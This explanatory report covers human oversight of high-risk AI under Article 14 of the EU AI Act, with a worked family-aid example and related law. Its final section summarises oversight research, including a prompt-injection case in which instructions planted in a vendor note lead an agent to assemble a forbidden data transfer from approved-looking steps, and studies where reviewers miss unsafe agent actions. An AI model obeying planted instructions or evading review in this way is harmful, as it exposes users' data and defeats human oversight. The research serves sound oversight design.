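# Human oversight of high-risk AI: the legal requirements, the stop button and remote biometric identification

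## What human oversight of AI means and where the duty comes from

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system while it works, can reject its output and can stop it. The European Union has written this into law for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the fullest legal statement of what such oversight involves, but it does not bind anyone yet. The first duties for these systems apply from December 2027.

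In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, teaches with an invented example, meant to be realistic, of a public authority that awards financial aid to families. Software analyses each family's application and proposes an amount, and a public official reviews each proposal and sets the amount.

An official using the software might start the morning with a few dozen proposals, each with its reasons in plain language. Most of them fit the family's circumstances, and the official confirms them. One is far too low for a household where both parents have just lost their jobs, because the software used last year's income. The official sets a higher amount, and the system records both the proposal and the final award. In the afternoon the official checks whether the awards follow the authority's policy, how often the software's predictions of hardship came true,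 and whether similar families get similar proposals. AESIA wants officials to receive all of that information. If large families suddenly began to get oddly small proposals, the official could switch the software off, and colleagues would handle applications by hand until someone found the fault.

The AI Act has names for most of the parties in this story. A *high-risk AI system* is one that the Act subjects to its strictest rules for permitted uses, either because it is part of a regulated product or because it serves a use on the list in the Act's Annex III. AESIA treats the aid software as high-risk. The *provider* is whoever builds an AI system, or has someone else build it, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in professional activity, here the public authority. The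 official is the *overseer*, the person a deployer assigns to watch a high-risk system and to intervene. (The Act has no single word for that role.)

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 will require providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. It is hard to see how a system would allow effective oversight if the official in front of the screen had no means of telling a good proposal from a bad one. Providers may still have work to do, since AESIA remarked in December 2025 that monitoring interfaces, which are common in traditional software, were usually still embryonic for AI.

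Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as the provider intended or misused in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. It matters most for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, including those on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency and accuracy. The natural reading is that the overseer is a backstop. A provider who knows that the aid software misreads the income of self-employed applicants should fix it rather than count on officials to catch the error every time.

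Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible. It can also, or instead, identify measures in advance for the deployer to carry out. For the aid software, a screen that releases no payment until an official confirms it would be a built-in measure, while a limit on how many cases one official handles in a day would be for the authority to carry out.

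*Recital 73*, the matching passage in the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), gives more detail on what the legislators intended. Where appropriate, the system should have operational limits that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. Overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the role, and the system should help them judge whether, when and how to step in.

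Paragraph 4 is the part that someone setting up oversight will use most. The provider will have to supply the system in such a way that overseers are able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The aid official would need to know, for example, that the software is weak on irregular incomes.
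- (b) Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which is exactly what the aid software does. AESIA suggests feeding officials some deliberately wrong proposals in a test environment to see whether they notice.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools and methods are available. A proposed sum of money means little to an official who cannot see the grounds for it.
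- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. To disregard an output is to leave it unused, to override it is to replace it with a human decision, and to reverse it is to undo its effect, for instance by paying a family that the authority had wrongly refused.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a *safe state*, a condition in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, causes no unacceptable harm. If switching off the aid software left families unpaid for a month, the state would not be safe.

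AESIA holds that (d) and (e), the powers to refuse and to interrupt, determine the level of human oversight. That seems only partly right, because those powers are of little use to an official who cannot tell when to use them, and (a) to (c) are meant to supply that judgement. Paragraph 4 also lists only abilities and does not oblige an overseer to override any outputs. An official who agrees with the software all year may be overseeing it well or may have stopped reading its outputs, and it is impossible to tell which from the approvals alone.

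Paragraph 5 adds a rule for *remote biometric identification* (RBI), which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A common example is face recognition in a public square. The deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The reason for the extra check, given in Recital 73, is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned.

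### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Article 14 does not use the three phrases people most often use to talk about oversight: "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command". They reached EU policy through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group that the Commission had appointed the year before. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI is human agency and oversight, and organisations can use these three approaches to achieve the oversight part.

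The High-Level Expert Group on AI repeated its definitions a year later in a checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Human in the loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human on the loop means a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. Human in command means a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use the system.

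The first two definitions are loose. An engineer who sets limits before launch and a guard who watches a live screen would both be on the loop, though they do different jobs. AESIA uses two versions of the definitions in one guide. The introduction follows the expert group, but a later chapter distinguishes the terms by timing. A person in the loop acts before the output takes effect, while a person on the loop checks afterwards and can reverse it.

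*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer way to distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, by asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene or reverse what it does. A compulsory sign-off still counts as a human in the loop, however routine it has become.

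An older scale of automation levels shows how a small change in human oversight can have a large effect. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Suppose a family is waiting for aid, and the official who reviews the software's proposed award falls ill. At level 5 the family gets no award, while at level 6 it gets whatever the software proposed, right or wrong.

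Human in command differs from the other two arrangements because it concerns the decision to have the system in the first place. In the aid example, that power would normally belong to the head of the authority rather than the official with the queue. AESIA regards it as necessary whichever of the other two a deployer picks. The expert group likewise invited organisations to tick as many of the three as applied.

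Article 14 seems to call for a human on the loop rather than in the loop, except for biometric matches. Paragraph 4 describes the abilities of someone who can step in, but it doesn't require approval of each output. Only paragraph 5 requires approval first, with two confirmations before anyone acts on a biometric match. Baum and Laux also place Article 14 on the loop, as an especially demanding form of it, because the overseer needs real preparation, a real capacity to intervene and a place from which to do so. AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases, and is wary of the alternative because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. The two positions are compatible, since AESIA is advising deployers on how much autonomy to allow, while Baum and Laux are classifying the role that the law describes.

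So a deployer cannot assume that a sign-off box satisfies Article 14. The aid official has two roles, approving individual awards (in the loop) and monitoring the software as a whole (on the loop). Baum and Laux warn that designers must treat this combination of roles as a problem to solve. Someone who approves proposals one at a time may not notice that the whole batch is skewed.

### From guidelines to legislation

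The expert group's guidelines were an ethical framework without legal force. The group published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out what binding rules might contain, and invited public comments on it.

The Commission proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk applications only, and human oversight was one of them. The right type and degree of oversight would depend on the intended use and the effects on the people concerned, an idea kept in Article 14(3). The White Paper listed four forms oversight could take, without claiming the list was complete. The last column of the table below applies the loop terms to these forms.

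| Form of oversight | The Commission's example | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| No output takes effect until a person has reviewed and validated it | Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits | In the loop |
| The output takes effect at once, and a person can intervene afterwards | An AI system rejects a credit card application, and human review remains possible | On the loop |
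| A person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in real time and deactivate it | A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for when a human decides that it is not safe | On the loop |
| Designers impose operating limits in advance | A driverless car stops in poor visibility, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead | On the loop only in the expert group's broad sense |

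Most of these examples have a counterpart in the Act. The driverless car's stop button corresponds to point (e) of Article 14(4), the later review of a credit decision to the power to reverse an output, and the designers' limits to Recital 73. The first example has no counterpart, because Article 14 does not reserve the refusal of benefits to a human. It therefore does not flatly prohibit an authority from letting its aid software decide by itself, under supervision. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, might well prohibit this. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux note that many readers take that wording to demand a human in the loop.

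The White Paper listed remote biometric identification under its own heading among the requirements, separate from general human oversight. The Commission wanted to treat it as high-risk in every sector. It believed existing law already limited the technology to uses that were justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards. It also promised a broad European debate on which circumstances, if any, could justify using it in public places. The White Paper did not yet suggest that two people should check each match.

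The expert group finished its checklist in July 2020, after a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. Several of its questions on oversight resemble the later requirements of Article 14. They cover whether the overseers have had specific training, whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether the organisation has taken particular measures because the system learns by itself or acts autonomously. The checklist was a voluntary self-assessment, and the group gave no guarantee that passing it had any legal effect.

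The Commission turned the idea into a legislative proposal in April 2021, with an *Explanatory Memorandum* that presented it as a set of harmonised rules on AI. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, then negotiated changes, including to the wording of the two-person check. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the final Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin to apply in stages over several years.

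### When the duties apply

In 2026 the legislators moved the dates for high-risk systems back. They did so in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which bears the date 8 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's overview, gives 27 July 2026 as the day it entered into force. The duties for high-risk systems, Article 14 among them, now apply from these dates:

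- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's online edition marks every passage that the amendment added or altered, and it marks none in this article. AESIA's guide, which quotes the full article as it stood before the amendment, has the same wording. Guidance on Article 14 from 2024 or 2025 therefore still describes the current text, though it usually gives the wrong dates.

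One reason for the delay was a lack of *harmonised standards*. These are European technical standards, and once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, anyone who follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, but the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament timeline, they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and the rest were still in development. The standard on human oversight is one of these, so for now anyone preparing for December 2027 can work from the text of Article 14, its recital and non-binding guides such as AESIA's.

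## Does the duty apply, and who carries it

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, so anyone planning oversight first has to find out whether a system is one. The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Anyone classifying a system should check the Commission's page for that version before relying on the draft's details.

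### The steps

The provider classifies its own system, and market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products, can check the result. Almost everything turns on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider can work through five questions:

1. Is it an AI system at all? The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that multiplies the number of children by a fixed sum would probably fall outside.
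2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a check by an outside body? If so, it is high-risk.
3. If not, does its purpose include a use on the list in Annex III? If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk.
4. Does a system on that list profile people? If so, it is high-risk and no exemption can help.
5. Does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply? If none does, the system is high-risk.

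### The product route

The relevant product laws are those listed in the Act's Annex I, which cover medical devices among other things. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties, also tightened the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Products that need an outside check only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer count either.

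The family-aid software from the Spanish guide is not a product under any of these laws, so this step does not make it high-risk. If the same authority ran a clinic with infusion pumps that an outside body must assess before sale, AI that halts a pump before it delivers an overdose would be high-risk. AI that rearranges the pump's menus for convenience would not be, as long as a bad menu could not harm a patient.

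*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warned in June that more AI in regulated products would count as high-risk under the draft guidelines than businesses may have assumed. The legislators signed the amendment a few weeks later, and the amendment prevails where it differs from the guidelines.

The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and other products that remain under the Act, the Commission can limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where the product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

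### Annex III and its exemptions

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, so software that plans a school's heating is not high-risk merely because it runs in a school.

Annex III covers AI systems used by a public authority, or on its behalf, to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and to grant or refuse them. The aid software does this, so it is covered. It would still be covered if the authority had hired a private company to run the assessments.

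The exemptions are for systems that do a listed job without materially influencing the decision. A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, but the European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also recognises no separate test of risk, so a system that meets none of the conditions isn't exempt, even if its provider argues that it is harmless in practice. The table applies the Commission's reading to other versions of the aid software.

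| Exemption | A version that could qualify | A version that could not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Files applications in fixed folders and flags incomplete forms | Marks documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scores them |
| (b) Improving the result of finished human work | Checks an official's completed award for contradictions | Works out a substantially different award |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Shows officials where completed awards depart from earlier ones | Proposes awards in live cases on the basis of earlier ones |
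| (d) Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions and internal guidelines an official may need | Recommends an outcome for a particular family |

Under (c), software may lead an official to change a completed award, but only after a proper human review. The official must examine the discrepancy and re-examine the evidence behind the original decision.

The actual aid software meets none of the four conditions because it recommends an amount for each family. Even if it met one, it would be high-risk because it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The aid software does this when it predicts hardship. Simply sorting applicants by age would not necessarily be profiling. The people profiled don't have to be the applicants. The Commission gives the example of a high-risk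 tool that evaluates recruiters as it looks for inconsistencies in their hiring decisions. A version of the aid software that rated individual officials would also be high-risk.

Splitting a high-risk system into parts doesn't remove the duty of human oversight. If a filing module feeds another module that proposes awards, the European Commission treats the combination as one high-risk system. It treats AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose the same way. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape the assessment of individual cases.

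A provider that uses an exemption will still have to record, before it markets the system, what the system is for, why it falls under Annex III, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile anyone. It will also have to register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortened the registration form but kept the obligation. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up a system in the database before they buy it, which seems an easy precaution for an authority whose supplier says Article 14 does not apply.

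Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups complain the draft could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. They have a point about general-purpose AI. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant assessing benefit claims. That is hard to object to, but a company that has never thought about benefit claims could also end up with a high-risk system because it described its chatbot too broadly.

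A provider can keep supplying an older model without meeting the high-risk rules if it lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before those rules apply. This lasts until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the draft guidelines say that providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

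### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an official approve every proposal. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and the aid software is meant to assess families, whether or not an official reads its proposals.

The idea also has a logical problem. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If having a reviewer took a system out of that class, any system that complied with Article 14 would no longer be subject to it, and the provider could drop the reviewer.

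Human involvement can still be evidence for an exemption. If officials assess every family themselves and the software only looks up legal provisions, this helps to show that the software's task is preparatory. The exemption then depends on the software's limited role rather than on how carefully someone checks it.

### What the provider and the deployer each do

Once the duties apply, the provider's work on oversight will come first. Article 13 will require the provider to describe its Article 14(3) measures in the instructions for use, including those built into the system and those left to the deployer, along with the system's known limits. The provider will also have to include an assessment of the oversight the system needs in its technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see. An authority using the aid software will need the instructions to know which measures to carry out.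 In them, the provider might warn that the software is weak on irregular incomes, cap the number of proposals one official should review in a day and explain how to switch the software off.

The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which the 2026 amendment left alone. The deployer will have to:

- use the system according to the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work;
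- monitor how the system operates;
- suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

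An authority needs to consider the duty to suspend when it sets up its procedures. An overseer may be the first to see that the software has started to underpay large families, but usually only someone with wider powers can take it out of service across the whole authority. The overseer needs to know whom to call, and that person needs a fallback for the families still waiting.

Public authorities and certain private deployers will also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, these deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

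Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An authority that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to propose aid awards would meet the last condition. It would then have all of a provider's duties, including designing the system so that people can oversee it.

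That would be difficult without help from the chatbot's original provider. The European Parliament and Council therefore spelled out in 2026 what that provider must supply: technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An authority should check for such a restriction before it builds anything.

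### Who answers when oversight fails

Each party is responsible for the duties it breaches. If the screen gives officials no way to reject a proposal, the provider is responsible for the design. If the screen works but the authority assigns oversight to a trainee who has no power to change an award, the authority is responsible. Both can be at fault for the same error. For example, the provider might know that the software misreads irregular incomes but fail to disclose this in the instructions. The authority might then wait until autumn to report the problem, even though its officials noticed it in spring.

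The Act places these duties on the organisation, not on the official personally. The organisation therefore has good reason to record who was overseeing the system, what training they had and what powers they held.

Under Article 99, providers and deployers face the same maximum fine for breaches, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. They also introduced penalties for original providers that withhold the help they owe to a deployer that has become a provider.

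A provider that misclassifies its system to escape the rules must make the system comply and can also face penalties. Each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined and how much, so the authority in the aid example might breach Article 26 without being fined.

Enforcement will sometimes be split between EU and national regulators. If a company built the aid software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the company, while a national regulator would supervise the authority using the software. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

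### Late standards and the 2026 delay

A provider will be free to meet Article 14 in its own way, but unless it follows a harmonised standard, it will have to show that its way is good enough. Guides and codes of practice carry no presumption of compliance.

Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A manufacturer therefore cannot use this option if there is no standard or substitute specification for human oversight.

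The standards bodies released the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, for public comment in summer 2026. Because it is still a draft, it gives no presumption of conformity. The drafters must deal with the comments, and the national standards bodies must approve the result, before the EU can cite it. The AI standards in general are late partly because the procedure is slow. Experts from many countries must agree on each text, and the Commission's first deadline gave them less than two years.

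The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because standards and guidance were late, and because member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. They thought keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs significantly, because companies would have had to comply without knowing how.

The Commission is partly to blame. Its classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were to start, and it missed the date by more than three months. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes this lateness as a key factor in the amendment's fast passage. More than 110 EU-based businesses had also joined the lobbying for a two-year pause. The official reasons are sound enough, but they also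 suited companies that already wanted more time.

The new dates do not depend on the standards, so the duties for Annex III systems will apply from December 2027 even if the oversight standard is unfinished, unless the legislators change the law again.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

An authority that uses AI to award aid already has a legal reason to consider human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

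In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank or an authority to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

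The ruling concerned credit scores, but its reasoning could also apply to the aid software. If officials accept nearly every proposal unchanged, a family could argue that the software's proposal was the real decision. An authority should be able to show that its officials examine cases and sometimes change the result.

The GDPR test depends on what people actually do with a system's output, so a reviewer who meaningfully assesses that output can take a decision outside Article 22. A reviewer cannot change the system's classification under the AI Act, which depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Both laws apply, and a reviewer who satisfies one does not automatically satisfy the other.

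### Oversight duties outside the EU

South Korea has the closest equivalent to the AI Act. Its AI Basic Act requires companies to arrange human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, loan screening and eligibility for public services. The duty took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), far below the AI Act's maximum, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

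The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on data protection instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make more such decisions than before if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

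California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions by businesses in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A Californian lender can therefore avoid the rules by employing such a reviewer, while an EU lender that uses AI to score people's credit will need capable overseers because its system is high-risk.

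## Matching the form of oversight to the system

Article 14(3) will require oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not specify what overseers should do day to day, whether at an authority with aid software or a hospital with insulin pumps. Their tasks depend mostly on how much the system does before a person has to act, and on whether it keeps changing once it is in use.

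### Autonomy and adaptiveness

Under the Act's definition, AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and some also show *adaptiveness*, meaning they can change their behaviour by learning after they have gone into use. A system can have a lot of one property and none of the other, although the phrase "self-learning autonomous system" makes them sound like the same thing.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system, however capable it is. For example, a developer can have the same language model draft a letter for a clerk to send, or let it send the letter itself. Providers can often choose how adaptive a system is too, since they can freeze a model before sale or let it keep learning from new data.

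The table places four systems on the two scales. The last is an *AI agent*, a system that works through a task in many steps and chooses each step itself. These steps can include opening files, running programs and sending messages.

| System | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | What an overseer can check | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed aid software that proposes awards | Low | None | Each proposal against the family's file | The applicants |
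| Insulin pump that sets doses by itself | High | None, if its dosing rules are fixed | Blood sugar, insulin given, warnings | The patient's body and habits |
| Aid software that retrains every quarter on past awards | Low | High | Each proposal, and each version against outside figures | The software itself |
| AI agent that does office work | High | Usually low between updates | Its plan, its requests for approval, its log and the result | The documents it reads and the tools it can reach |

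The agent scores low for adaptiveness because its model usually stays the same until the provider updates it. The agent can still behave differently from day to day because it reads different things, and an attacker can plant instructions in what it reads.

An authority can test a fixed version of the aid software on old cases before using it, and officials can then check its proposals one by one. The test result holds as long as the applicants stay much the same. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a medical example in which a new X-ray machine may produce images that look different from those a model was trained on, and the model's results may change even though the model has not. A factory closure could similarly change who applies for aid and so affect the software's results. Even a fixed tool therefore needs a new test when the conditions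 in which it is used change.

For the insulin pump, AESIA describes a doctor who validates or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient receives it. This can work for a few doses a day. But a pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each patient, and no clinic could approve them all. Its overseer has to monitor the effects instead, such as whether the patient's blood sugar stays in range, and check that the sensor still works, since a sensor fault can lead to a dangerous dose, as in AESIA's own example.

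### Systems that keep learning

A system *drifts* when its outputs gradually become less accurate or less fair. A fixed system drifts because the world changes, but a learning system can also drift because of what it learns. This can happen through a *feedback loop*, in which the system's outputs influence the data it later learns from.

An invented example shows how quickly this can add up. The aid software learns each quarter from the previous quarter's awards, and a flaw in how it reads incomes makes each version propose 5% less than the average award it learned from. The families in one group need €1,000 each. The first version proposes €950. Officials notice one low proposal in five and restore it to €1,000, so the average award is €960. The second version learns from those awards and proposes €912. Officials again correct one in five, and the third version proposes about €883.

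If *p* is the current proposal and *c* is the share of proposals that officials correct, the next proposal is 0.95 × [(1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × 1,000]. If officials correct one proposal in five, the proposals level off near €792, more than a fifth below what the families need. If they correct one in two, the proposals level off near €905.

An official who compares each proposal with last quarter's awards will see little wrong, because the awards have fallen too. The authority needs to compare proposals with figures that the software has not influenced, such as household costs, or with a sample of files that officials assess without seeing a proposal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for effective oversight, lists mismatches with valid outside benchmarks among the signs an overseer should look for. It also recommends a separate layer of "systemic" oversight,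 in which people look at results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The official with the queue would handle single cases and report anything odd to the people in that layer.

Article 15(4) of the Act, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, addresses feedback loops. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn will have to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later input, or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any loops that remain. The aid software's provider could train it only on awards that officials had set without seeing its proposals. This would break the loop, but the authority would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

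As a system learns, it can also become one that nobody has assessed. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it will have to pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a *substantial modification* will require a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. Examples on the Commission's *Recital 128* page include a change of operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and any change of intended purpose.

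The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, because a system that learned every day might otherwise need a new assessment every day. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The aid software's provider might document that it will retrain the software each quarter on the same kinds of data, and that the average proposal for any group of families may change by no more than 3%. If a new version cut the proposals for large families by 8%, it would exceed the documented limit and might need a new assessment. The overseers should have the provider's limits and a record of versions and dates so that they can notice such a change.

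How this works is less clear for medical devices, which must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds that the scope of the two sets of rules is unclear for devices that keep learning. A hospital considering a pump that learns its patients' habits should ask the manufacturer which changes the conformity assessment covered.

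An authority that wants to retrain the aid software on its own files should first check whether the provider's plan allows it. Otherwise, the authority may itself become the provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, notes this risk for anyone who modifies a system.

Providers will have to monitor their systems after sale, which adds to the protection overseers give against drift. Recital 155, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this monitoring key to dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning. A provider with forty customers may see a pattern that is too faint to show in one authority's files.

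### What a person can see of an agent's work

An agent can do something forbidden without taking any step that looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

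The amount of material to review is also a problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that extended use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. Theirs is a position paper, but users' experience supports at least the first claim. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, one short command looked routine but ran a script that could have contained anything.

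Better information helps people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each volunteer 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts as the log, but with a single statement of what the action would do, and approved 24%. With such small groups, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 39 with the log and 33 with the combined statement.

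People can also work hard at oversight and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of the steps an agent takes when operating a computer. People found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy hardly improved. A manager therefore cannot judge from an overseer's activity or confidence whether the oversight is effective.

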